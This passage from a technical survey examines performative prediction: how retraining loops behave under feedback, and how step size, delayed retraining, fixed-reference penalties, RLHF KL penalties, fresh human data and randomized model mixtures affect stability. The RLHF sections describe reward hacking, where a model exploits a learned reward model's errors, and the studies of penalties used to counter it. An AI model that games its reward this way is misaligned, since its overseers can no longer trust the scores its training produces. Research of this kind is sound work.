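The synthetic test used self-reinforcing feedback, so its result does not show that strong feedback favours batches in general. At b = 0.9, the observed gap is only a tenth of the true error, so the best response to the latest data is to move all the way to the new fit. At b = −0.9, a full refit takes 22 rounds to reduce the error tenfold, but a half step does so in one round.

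More updates per deployment also mean a larger total step. If each update moves the working copy a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, n updates move it, on average, a fraction 1 − 0.9^n of the way toward the average outcome. At b = −1.5, the loop converges only if this fraction is below 0.8, the step-size limit for that feedback strength. Fifteen updates per deployment give 0.794, and the loop converges very slowly. Sixteen give 0.815, and it diverges. Adding updates to each deployment without making each update smaller can therefore destabilize a loop that was converging.

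Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, extended the comparison to losses that may have several minima, as is usual with neural networks. There may then be no unique best fit, so they look for a model whose average gradient is close to zero on the data it produces. They prove that greedy deployment reaches a model whose squared gradient is at most of order ε. For lazy deployment, the bound falls to order ε² with enough updates per deployment. Greedy deployment achieves the same order with exact gradients, which suggests that batching helps by reducing sampling noise.

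Batching also has practical advantages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point to the technical work of releasing a model and the burden on people who must adapt to each new one. Farina and Perdomo describe a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen models a year. A method that uses extra data to reduce the number of deployments is attractive for such a platform, although randomizing among models can also stabilize a loop with few deployments.

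### Letting people finish reacting

The standard distribution map assumes that people respond fully as soon as a model is deployed. But applicants may need months to learn what a lender rewards, and a developer who retrains before then will fit the model to a mixture of old and new behaviour. According to a 2021 analysis by Zrnic and colleagues, cited in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, separating the pace of model updates from the pace of the population's response can stabilize learning.

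Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the standard map with a rule in which each round's data depend on both the deployed model and the previous round's data. If the developer keeps the same model deployed, the data approach a settled distribution that depends only on that model. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the population shifts its behaviour each round to the settled response to the current model, and the rest stays as it was. The target is a stable pair of a model and its settled distribution, where the model is the best fit to that distribution.

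Immediate retraining fits a new model to the latest data in every round. Delayed retraining keeps each model deployed until the data have nearly settled, then fits the next one. Both procedures use the same fitting method.

Brown and colleagues use one constant, ε, to limit how strongly each round's data depend on the model and on the previous data. They prove that immediate retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, which for squared loss means ε below 1/2. A simple example shows that the limit of 1/2 cannot be raised. In it, each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction to the latest outcome, so the next outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the prediction, and the outcomes grow without limit if ε is above 1/2.

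Waiting does not help in this example. If the prediction m stays fixed, outcomes settle at (1 + εm)/(1 − ε), which gives a feedback strength b of ε/(1 − ε). This exceeds 1 exactly when ε exceeds 1/2, so delayed and immediate retraining start to fail at the same value of ε.

When both procedures converge, immediate retraining has the better bound on elapsed time. It needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/d) to come within distance d of the stable model. Delayed retraining needs about log(1/d) retrainings, each preceded by about log(1/d) rounds of waiting, so its total number of rounds grows with the square of log(1/d). Reducing d from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the bound for immediate retraining and quadruples it for delayed retraining.

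Delay can still reduce the number of retrainings. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender facing three equal groups of applicants, each a copy of the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues had used. The first group responded to the current model, the second to the previous one, and the third to the one before that. In the delayed version, the lender retrained every third round, once all three groups were responding to the current model. They tested response strengths of ε = 1, 25 and 75 over 300 rounds.

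The delayed lender needed fewer retrainings to settle at ε = 1 and 25, but the immediate lender settled in fewer rounds at every strength considered. At ε = 1 and 25, accuracy was similar under the two procedures and rose well before the models had settled. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly with delay. The researchers had conjectured that waiting would be fairer to the groups that learn late. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group under immediate retraining and 2.09% more under delay. The researchers considered this difference too small to claim an advantage for either method.

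### When the wait removes the damping

Waiting has a drawback under self-defeating feedback, which the gradual-response model can show through a calculation that Brown and colleagues do not make. Suppose that in the one-number loop, a share q of the gap between current outcomes and the settled response closes each round. The developer has just retrained, setting the prediction equal to the average outcome, and now waits n rounds before retraining again.

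After n rounds, a share (1 − q)^n of the original gap remains. The new prediction is therefore (1 − q)^n times the old prediction plus 1 − (1 − q)^n times the settled outcome, s + b·m. Each retraining multiplies the error by

(1 − q)^n + b·(1 − (1 − q)^n).

This is the multiplier for a damped update with a step size of 1 − (1 − q)^n. If people respond slowly and the developer retrains every round, the slow response has the same effect as a small step, and waiting makes the step larger. With q = 0.5, the multipliers are as follows.

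| Rounds between retrainings | b = −1.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.875 | 0.925 | 1.375 |
| 3 | −1.19 | 0.913 | 1.438 |
| Until the response settles | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

At b = −1.5, retraining every round removes three quarters of the error each time. Retraining every second round barely converges, and retraining every third round makes the error grow. Waiting removes the damping that the population's slow response had provided.

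The route forecast from the previous section has the same feedback strength, and its stable value on rainy days is 38 minutes. Suppose the forecast and the actual trip both start at 50 minutes, and drivers make half of their remaining adjustment on each rainy day. If the service retrains after every rainy day, its next three forecasts are 35, 38.8 and 37.8 minutes. If it retrains after every third rainy day, they are about 24, 55 and 18 minutes.

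The example with three groups of loan applicants leads to a similar conclusion. If the one-number loop has three equal groups, each responding to a different one of the last three models, immediate retraining on all of them averages their responses and converges when b is between −3 and 1. Waiting until every group has caught up before retraining narrows that range to the original −1 to 1. Brown and colleagues' guarantee for this case covers only ρ below 1, where both procedures converge.

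Waiting does not stabilize the loop when b is above 1, because the multiplier is above 1 for every interval. A longer interval makes the error grow more slowly per round, since the model changes less often, but each retraining moves the model further in the wrong direction. For b between 0 and 1, waiting reduces the number of retrainings needed but never the number of rounds. At b = 0.9 and q = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes 45 rounds and 45 retrainings if the developer retrains every round, or 78 rounds and 26 retrainings if the developer retrains every three rounds.

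Waiting is most useful when the loop is self-defeating and people respond very slowly. With b = −1.5 and q = 0.1, immediate retraining leaves 24% of the error after five rounds, while a single retraining at the end of the fifth round leaves about 2%. Retraining only every 16 rounds makes the loop diverge. The developer needs to know both the strength of the feedback and the speed of the response to choose a good interval. A developer who can estimate the settled response from early outcomes has less reason to wait for it.

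### Using the data collected during the wait

Delayed retraining, as Brown and colleagues define it, discards all data collected before the last round of each interval. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) proposed using these data too. They study reinforcement learning, where the model is a policy that chooses actions to earn rewards, in an environment that gradually changes in response to the policy.

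Mixed delayed repeated retraining deploys the same policy for k rounds and then trains the next policy on samples from all k rounds. Each round contributes v times as many samples as the one before, with v above 1, because the environment has had longer to respond. In the main experiments, k was 3 and v was 1.1, so the three rounds supplied about 30%, 33% and 37% of the training data. If each round yields the same amount of data, the method can train with these proportions on about 2.7 times as much data as a method that uses only one round.

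Rank and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where two agents control one actor. The first agent, the learner, proposes each move. The second can override the move but incurs a penalty for doing so, and it values some squares differently from the learner. At first, the second agent never intervenes. In each round, its policy becomes a weighted average of its previous policy and a new response to the learner, with weight w on the new response. A higher w therefore makes the environment change faster.

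The mixed method settled faster than both immediate and ordinary delayed retraining at w = 0.15 and w = 0.5, and its results varied less across 20 trials. Changing k to 5 or 10, or v to values up to 1.8, made little difference. The researchers measured how quickly each method approached the average of its own last ten policies, which could favour a method that settles on a poor policy. They therefore also compared the methods' final rewards, which were similar.

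The mixed method also performed best at w = 0.85 and 0.95, where the second agent responds almost completely within one round, so waiting longer makes little difference. This result surprised Rank and colleagues, who attribute it to the larger training sample. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for collecting more data than for letting the environment settle.

Mixing can also restore some of the damping that waiting removes, because the earlier rounds contain less of the response. In the one-number loop with b = −1.5 and q = 0.5, training on the third round alone multiplies the error by −1.19. Training on all three rounds in the proportions above makes the loop converge, and each retraining eventually cuts the error by about half.

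### The cost of leaving an error in place

While waiting to retrain, the developer may already know that the model is wrong. On a platform that deploys 24 times a year, a mistake discovered at the start of an interval stays in place for about 15 days. If b is 0.9 and people respond fully within each interval, reducing an error tenfold takes 22 retrainings, or 11 months. A platform whose users respond within a day could achieve the same reduction in 22 days by retraining daily, if it had enough data.

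One way to measure this drawback is to add up the size of the error over all rounds. With b = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the total is 20 times the initial error if the developer retrains every round, 27 times if they retrain every second round, and 34 times if they retrain every third. Even in the slow self-defeating loop where waiting five rounds worked well, the total rises from 4 to 5.1 times the initial error, because the error stays at its initial size until the first retraining.

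Waiting makes some errors easier to detect. In the earlier example, the model predicts 5 but its stable prediction is 10 (s = 1 and b = 0.9). Suppose the average outcome also starts at 5 and half of the remaining response occurs each round. The average outcome is then 5.25 after one round and approaches 5.5 with a longer wait, so the gap between the prediction and the average outcome grows from 0.25 to nearly 0.5. The developer could instead keep retraining every round and collect larger samples, which would make the smaller gap detectable without leaving the old model in place.

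## The case for holding the model to a fixed reference

A developer can penalize a new model for its distance from the previous model or from a fixed reference model chosen in advance. The two penalties look almost identical in code, but only the fixed-reference penalty can stabilize a loop whose feedback strength b is above 1.

In the one-number loop, suppose the developer chooses the new prediction m′ to minimize the squared error plus w times the squared distance from m. The result is a weighted average of the outcome and the old prediction:

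m′ = (s + b·m + w·m)/(1 + w) = m + (s + b·m − m)/(1 + w).

This is a damped update with a step size of 1/(1 + w), so no weight can stabilize a loop with b above 1. If the penalty instead measures the distance from a fixed reference r, the update becomes

m′ = (s + b·m + w·r)/(1 + w).

The feedback is now b/(1 + w), so the loop converges if 1 + w is larger than the absolute value of b. With b = 1.5 and w = 1, the error shrinks to three quarters of its size each round instead of growing by half.

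The drawback is that the penalty moves the loop's resting point to (s + w·r)/(1 + w − b). With s = 1, b = 1.5 and w = 1, the loop settles at 2 + 2r. The stable point without the penalty is −2, and the penalized loop settles there only if r is also −2. If r is 0, which is 2 away from that stable point, the loop settles at 2, which is 4 away.

The loop multiplies any error in the reference by w/(1 + w − b). When b is above 1, this factor is above 1 for every penalty weight w that stabilizes the loop. At b = 1.5, it is 6 for w = 0.6, 2 for w = 1 and 1.11 for w = 5, so the distortion is greatest when the penalty is barely strong enough to stabilize the loop. Self-defeating feedback shrinks the error, leaving 29% of it at b = −1.5 and w = 1.

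The error stays visible, since the model predicts 2 while outcomes average 4. Dropping the penalty to close this gap would restart the runaway growth in predictions, which would rise to 4, 7 and 11.5 in the next three rounds.

A fixed reference helps a model keep up when the world changes for reasons other than the model's own influence. If s drifts steadily and b = 0.9, a penalty of w = 1 leaves the model 1.8 rounds behind its resting point, compared with 10 rounds for unpenalized retraining. However, the penalized model responds far too little, because its resting point moves by only 0.91 for each unit of change in s, compared with 10 without the penalty.

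### Why rankings survive and absolute values do not

A video platform that only ranks videos needs its predictions to be in the right order more than at the right scale. Hardt proved that a penalty can preserve this order under self-reinforcing feedback of any strength. In the simplest case, all videos have the same feedback strength b, and a penalty of weight w toward zero makes each prediction settle at s/(1 + w − b), where s is the video's quality. The divisor is positive and the same for every video, so the order doesn't change.

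If three videos have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, measured as watch time above a typical level, and b is 1.5, a weight of 1 gives predictions of 2, 4 and 6, while a weight of 3 gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Retraining recovers the ratios between the qualities, but the developer's choice of weight sets the scale. For any positive b, a weight of 2b is enough to make retraining converge, and each round then removes more than half of the remaining error.

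At the stable point of the unpenalized loop, the predictions for these videos would be −2, −4 and −6. These predictions would be accurate, since the best video's outcome would be 3 + 1.5 × (−6), or −6, but a platform that sorted by them would show the worst video first. Hardt shows how to calculate b from successive models, and a developer who knows b can convert the penalized predictions into these stable ones. When b is above 1, the conversion makes the predictions more accurate but reverses the ranking.

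Rescaling is an alternative to the penalty. After each retraining, the platform multiplies all predictions by a common factor that returns the prediction vector to length 1, then deploys them. The next fit equals the quality vector, of length α, plus b times the deployed vector. Feedback enlarges the part of the vector unrelated to quality, but rescaling shrinks it again, while quality contributes the same amount every round. Hardt proves that the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and quality falls to at most b/(α + b) of its previous value each round. The method fails only if the predictions start exactly opposite to quality.

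In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on how the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. This makes the factor 0.9, so a ranking that starts at a right angle to quality, meaning unrelated to it, comes within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds. The theorem doesn't cover self-defeating feedback, and a simple case shows why. If α = 1 and b = −1.5 and the model starts with the correct ranking, the next fit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times quality. Rescaling turns this into the reverse ranking, and the next round restores the correct one.

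The proof that order survives depends on every video having the same b. If b varies, each prediction settles at s/(1 + w − b) with its own video's b, and the order can change. For example, a video of quality 1 might play automatically and have b = 1.5, while a video of quality 2 has b = 0.5. At w = 1 their predictions settle at 2 and 1.33, so the worse video ranks first. The loop is stable for any w above 0.5, but the better video ranks first only if w is above 1.5.

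The reference must also be the same for every video. Hardt's penalty meets this condition because it pulls every prediction toward zero. If the reference value r differs between videos but the feedback strength b does not, the final order follows s + w·r, where s is a video's quality and w is the weight of the penalty. For example, when b = 1.5 and w = 1, the predictions for two videos with qualities of 1 and 2 and reference values of 3 and 1 settle at 8 and 6, so the worse video ranks first. Using an earlier ranker as the reference can therefore carry its mistakes into every later ranking, and raising w makes this worse.

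Hardt's basic result also assumes that outcomes respond linearly to the model, that every kind of video keeps appearing, and that one video's prediction does not affect another's outcome. The recursion without a penalty also holds for click probabilities if their log-odds respond linearly to the model, but the exact division by 1 + w comes from squared loss. If videos compete for the same slots, a large enough penalty still makes the loop converge, but each prediction settles on a mixture of several videos' signals, so the predictions may not rank the videos in the same order as the signals do.

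The penalty works well with small steps. When both are used, each round multiplies the error by 1 − h(1 + w − b), where h is the step size. The error shrinks if the weight w exceeds b − 1 and the step is small enough to prevent overshooting when b is strongly negative. Hardt proves convergence under the same condition on the weight for a model that takes one gradient step per observation, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

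### A penalty threshold in reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the argument to policies that change both their rewards and how their environment moves between states. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The learner maximizes reward minus λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these numbers. Because the total number of discounted visits is fixed, this penalty pulls the learner toward spreading its visits evenly across states and actions, and this even spread is in effect the fixed reference.

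They prove that repeated retraining converges at a geometric rate if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. As in the one-number loop, a large enough penalty can offset any given strength of feedback.

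The guaranteed threshold is far too high to use. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, it is about 2 million. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so with such a penalty the rewards would have almost no effect on the learned policy. Mandal and colleagues also bound how much reward is lost by adding the penalty, and the bound shrinks to zero as the feedback does. But it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9, so it is too loose to be of much use when feedback is strong enough to need the penalty.

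Much smaller weights worked in their simulations, which used a grid world like the one in Rank and colleagues' experiments but let them adjust how smoothly the other agents responded. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the response was very abrupt. When the smoothness was fixed at a higher level, retraining settled only if λ was large enough, and it settled faster as λ rose. These results support the existence of a threshold. They don't show how the final policy compares with the performative optimum, because the simulations measured the distance between successive policies and the distance from the best policy for the current environment.

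Someone may also tamper with the training data, for example by creating fake accounts on a recommendation platform. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) assume an adversary can replace a share of the data arbitrarily. Their method combines the penalty with robust gradient estimates. It converges to an approximately stable policy whose error bound grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so the bound doubles when that share rises from 1% to 4%. In the one-number loop, the penalty alone gives some protection. A constant distortion c in the outcomes moves the resting point by c/(1 + w − b). At b = 0.9, this shift is 10c without a penalty (w = 0) and 0.91c with w = 1.

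### The penalty used to train language models

Developers of language models use a fixed reference mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that maximizes this learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference, often the supervised fine-tuned model, which was trained on example answers before RLHF.

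The penalty is w times the KL divergence (relative entropy) between the new model and the reference. The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the reference's. It is zero when the models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

In the known solution, set out in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the best model under the penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/w), where w is the penalty weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%, and A's reward is higher by 1. The probability of A rises to 40% at w = 1, 65% at w = 0.5 and 99.98% at w = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. The paper also shows that the divergence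 from the reference cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by w.

If people's preferences also respond to the deployed model, this formula gives a loop much like the one-number loop. Let ℓ be the log-odds of answer A over answer B, and suppose that deploying a model with log-odds ℓ gives A a reward advantage of s + c·ℓ. With a fixed reference ℓ₀, each round sets ℓ′ = ℓ₀ + (s + c·ℓ)/w. The feedback strength is c/w, so the loop converges when w exceeds the absolute value of c. It multiplies any error in the reference by w/(w − c), which is 2 when w = 2c.

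If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest model before each round, the update is ℓ′ = ℓ + (s + c·ℓ)/w. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 + c/w, so the distance grows whenever c is positive. Even with no feedback (c = 0), ℓ moves by s/w every round without limit. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same distinction for a fixed reward. Training with a fixed reference optimizes for the best model near the initial one. Updating the reference each round limits the size of each change, but ultimately optimizes the reward without any penalty.

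### Keeping or resetting the reference

An early experiment gave little support to the usual penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller reward model to imitate it. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial model. It made the score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, although this result appeared sensitive to the training settings.

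*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares three starting points for the language model's training in each of four rounds: the original SFT model, the latest model, and an interpolation between the previous round's starting and final models. The KL penalty measured distance from the starting point, so moving the starting point also moved the reference. In each round, the current language model, which had 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters judged pairs of answers, and a new reward model learned from the judgments. The language model then trained for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

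Returning to the SFT model every round was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest model, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while a comparable run from the SFT model improved every round. Interpolation improved steadily but did not catch up, and it did not recover the seeds that had gone furthest wrong. Training the reward model on judgments from all rounds also helped, though gains shrank after the third round for most methods.

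This is evidence for returning to a fixed starting point, but not for the penalty itself. The penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so a model 200 nats from its reference, roughly where first-round performance collapsed, lost 0.02 in reward. The gold model's preferences also never changed in response to the language model, so the experiment tested how errors accumulate under fixed preferences, not the feedback represented by c.

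Other researchers favour moving the reference because a fixed one can hold back learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term increasingly dominated training in long runs and shrank the updates. Its remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimizer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared such resets with a fixed penalty, using a single reward model throughout. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers. A gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1-Nano judged the responses to instructions.

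| Task and model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped greatly in three of the four summarization tests and made little difference, or did some harm, elsewhere. In theory, i rounds of training with resets have the same optimum as one round with a fixed reference and a penalty of w/i. But Ackermann and colleagues could not match the resets on summaries by lowering the fixed penalty, so a weaker penalty does not explain the gain. They attribute the gain to the path training takes. Long training between resets led to models whose reward changed little when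 the researchers perturbed their parameters, and the reward model was more accurate on those models' answers. Penalizing large gradients directly, with no reference, did better on instructions than either resets or a fixed reference.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with a fixed reference. A gradient step raises an answer's score in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 10%, a nearly equal answer has reward 0.99 and probability 60%, and a bad answer has reward 0 and probability 30%. A small step raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best answer, because the nearly equal answer's score rises much more.

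Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this process, which they call coverage collapse, makes the best answer exponentially rare and recovery exponentially slow. This happens even though the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal final model restrains the model only after the best answer has almost disappeared. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at every stage, because the model has to move only a short distance in each one. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms that reset the reference reach a nearly optimal model. The resources these algorithms need depend on how often the initial model gave optimal answers.

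Their proofs and the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues keep the reward fixed, so moving toward the unpenalized optimum is the aim. In a retraining loop with positive c, the same movement becomes a runaway. A developer could plausibly reset the reference while training against one reward model, then return to a fixed model before collecting new human judgments. That would combine the advantage of resets with the robustness that Wolf and colleagues found, but neither experiment tested the combination.

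### Fresh human data as the reference

Human-written text can anchor a language model in the same way as a penalty. Suppose a share φ of each new model's training text is fresh human text and the rest is the latest model's output. Minimizing the loss on this mixture is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the model's output plus w = φ/(1 − φ) times the loss on the human text. Under Hardt's idealization of perfect reproduction, a model trained only on its own output has b = 1. If a tenth of the text is fresh, w is 1/9, which reduces b to 0.9. The loop settles exactly on the distribution of the human text, so this anchor introduces no error.

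The fresh share can shrink over time without leaving a permanent error, as long as the shares add up to infinity, which is Hardt's condition. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet it, and the error falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of its initial size. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the error never falls below half its initial size.

When developers keep all earlier data, the effect of each round's fresh human text depends on its share of the entire pool. A steady supply of human text is therefore not enough if generated text grows too fast. Suppose each round adds fresh text equal to half the original pool, while enough generated text arrives to double the pool every round. About 58% of the initial error then never goes away. If both kinds of text arrived at a constant rate, the error would fade, though very slowly.

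In Hardt's model, a language model trained only on its own output stays exactly as it was, so the failure known as model collapse does not occur. Hardt cites work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and others in which models repeatedly trained on generated data lost parts of the original distribution or otherwise degenerated. One reason for the difference is that real training uses finite samples. A phrase that appears in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 generated sentences. A model that reproduces such a batch stops generating the phrase, and further training on its own output cannot restore it.

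According to Hardt, the same calculation shows why fresh or accumulated data help, as Bertrand and colleagues (2024) and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found. Suppose the model trains on n sentences each round and estimates how often a phrase occurs. Let V be the variance of that estimate when all n sentences are human-written.

- If each round uses only the latest model's output, the variance initially grows by about V every round.
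- If a tenth of each batch is fresh human text, the variance levels off at about 5.3V.
- If each round adds n generated sentences to a pool that began with n human ones, the variance never exceeds 1.64V, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

Accumulation without fresh human text stops the drift but also preserves any error in the original sample. If the phrase was missing from the first n sentences, it stays missing. If 100 of the 1,000 sentences in each batch are fresh human text, the phrase has about a 10% chance of returning each round.

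A fresh-data anchor works only if the developer can tell human text from generated text. If a quarter of the text labeled human actually comes from the latest model, the effective fresh share falls from 10% to 7.5%, and halving an error takes about nine rounds instead of seven. If that quarter instead comes from one old model whose output remains in circulation, the loop settles on a mixture that contains a quarter of the old model's error.

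## The case for randomizing what is deployed

Smaller steps, longer waits and penalties all keep a single model deployed at any one time. Randomization offers alternatives, which researchers have proposed for three purposes. Drawing a past model at random for each person can stabilize a loop that has no stable point. Making some decisions at random, or leaving some people untouched by the model, provides data that the model did not shape. Sampling a model's outputs in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always giving the most likely one, stops retraining from exaggerating what is already common.

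### A loop with no stable point

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 1/2, and that students graduate if they get help and drop out if they don't. The model predicts a single risk, between 0 and 1, for a group of similar students. If it predicts 1, the school helps them all, nobody drops out, and retraining sets the prediction to 0. The school then helps nobody, everyone drops out, and retraining sets the prediction back to 1.

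The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues devised the underlying example to show that a loop can have no stable point. Even a prediction of exactly 1/2 isn't stable, because the school then withholds help and every student drops out. Smaller steps shrink the swings around 1/2 but can't make the predictions settle.

When the response is smooth, a stable point usually does exist, but the search for it can be intractable once ρ is slightly above 1. The January 2026 proof in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* disguises a known hard problem as a retraining loop. Let T be a continuous rule that turns any allowed set of parameters into another allowed set. Finding parameters that T leaves unchanged is hard in general. Now suppose that people respond in such a way that retraining replaces the model x with

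(1 − λ)·x + λ·T(x).

The stable points of this loop are exactly the parameters that T leaves unchanged. If λ is small, ρ is at most slightly above 1, but the developer must then locate the stable point more precisely to solve the original problem. A damped update with step size λ has the same formula, so damping does not make the hard cases easy.

Finding a stable point stays hard even with squared loss and a linear response, if each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. A line of algebra is enough when there is one parameter, but when there are many, some will sit at 0 or 1. Because each parameter can be at 0, at 1 or in between, every added parameter triples the number of combinations for a developer who tries them all. The paper also proves that any method that learns about the loop only by retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case. A strong enough penalty would bring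 ρ below 1, but the paper warns that this can remove the stable points worth finding.

These are worst-case results. The route forecast with b = −1.5 has ρ = 1.5, but a damped update reaches its stable point in a few rounds.

### Choosing at random among past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The developer draws one of several models at random for each person, and the mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the resulting data. The mixture's stability gap is its average loss minus that of the best single model on the same data.

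Mixing the two models that alternate in the school example does not work. If the school uses predictions of 0 and 1 equally often, every prediction is wrong and the average squared error is 1, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. An equal mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 is nearly stable. One of these predictions leads to dropping out and the other to graduation, so outcomes split evenly. The average error is 0.255, and no single prediction could have had an error below 0.25 on those outcomes.

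Such mixtures come from no-regret learning, a branch of machine learning that makes no assumptions about how data are generated. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer deploys the models of any such learner one after another, the uniform mixture over all T models has an expected stability gap of at most the regret divided by T. The theorem holds for every distribution map, including those with jumps.

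The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary rival model.

1. Drawing a model from the mixture amounts to drawing one of the T rounds at random. The mixture's disadvantage against the rival is therefore the average, over rounds, of the expected difference in loss on that round's distribution.
2. In each round, the learner fixes its model before the data arrive. The observed difference in loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected one, and the errors average out to zero across rounds.
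3. The observed differences add up to at most the regret, because the rival can't beat the best model in hindsight.

The last step works in a retraining loop because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who chooses each round's data after seeing the learner's model. People who react to a model are a milder case of such an opponent.

Refitting on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. In the school example, starting from 0, it gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third prediction on, every second one is exactly 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from above. The general bound on the stability gap is G²/(2γ) × (ln T + 1)/T, where γ is the curvature of the loss and G is an upper bound on its slope. Here the first factor is 1, so the bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds. The actual gap is about 0.025 at that point and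 falls to 0.003 after 1,000 rounds.

| Type of loss | No-regret method | How the stability gap shrinks over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Refitting on all data, or gradient steps proportional to 1/t | (log T)/T |
| Convex | Gradient steps proportional to 1/√t | 1/√T |
| Squared or logistic loss in a linear model with d parameters | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | d·(log T)/T |

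For strongly convex losses, the rate nearly matches earlier guarantees for single models, which required ρ to be below 1. These rates are for the expected gap. The high-probability version of the theorem adds a term that shrinks only as 1/√T.

### How few deployments suffice

With the no-regret method, reducing the gap tenfold takes roughly ten times as many deployments if the loss is strongly convex and a hundred times as many if it is only convex. In a September 2026 follow-up, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments needed for a gap of ε to about d·log(1/ε), ignoring constants and smaller factors, by repeatedly shrinking the set of candidate models.

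1. Deploy a model near the centre of the remaining candidates and collect a batch of data.
2. Estimate the gradient of the loss at that model. It points toward the candidates that fit the batch worse, so discard that side.
3. Repeat until the remaining region is tiny.
4. Without deploying anything further, compute how often to use each deployed model so that the mixture is stable.

In the school example, the method would first deploy 0.5. Everyone drops out, so it discards all lower predictions. It then deploys 0.75 and nobody drops out, so it discards all higher predictions. The seventh prediction is about 0.508, and an equal mixture of the first and seventh has a gap of 0.004. Refitting on the full history takes about 770 rounds to reach a gap that small.

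The saving in deployments depends on the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and a target gap of 0.01, d·log(1/ε) is 46, or about two years of deployments for a platform that deploys 24 models a year. With a million parameters, it is 4.6 million. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when ε is below 1/d. Each deployment also needs a batch whose size grows as 1/ε², or as 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex.

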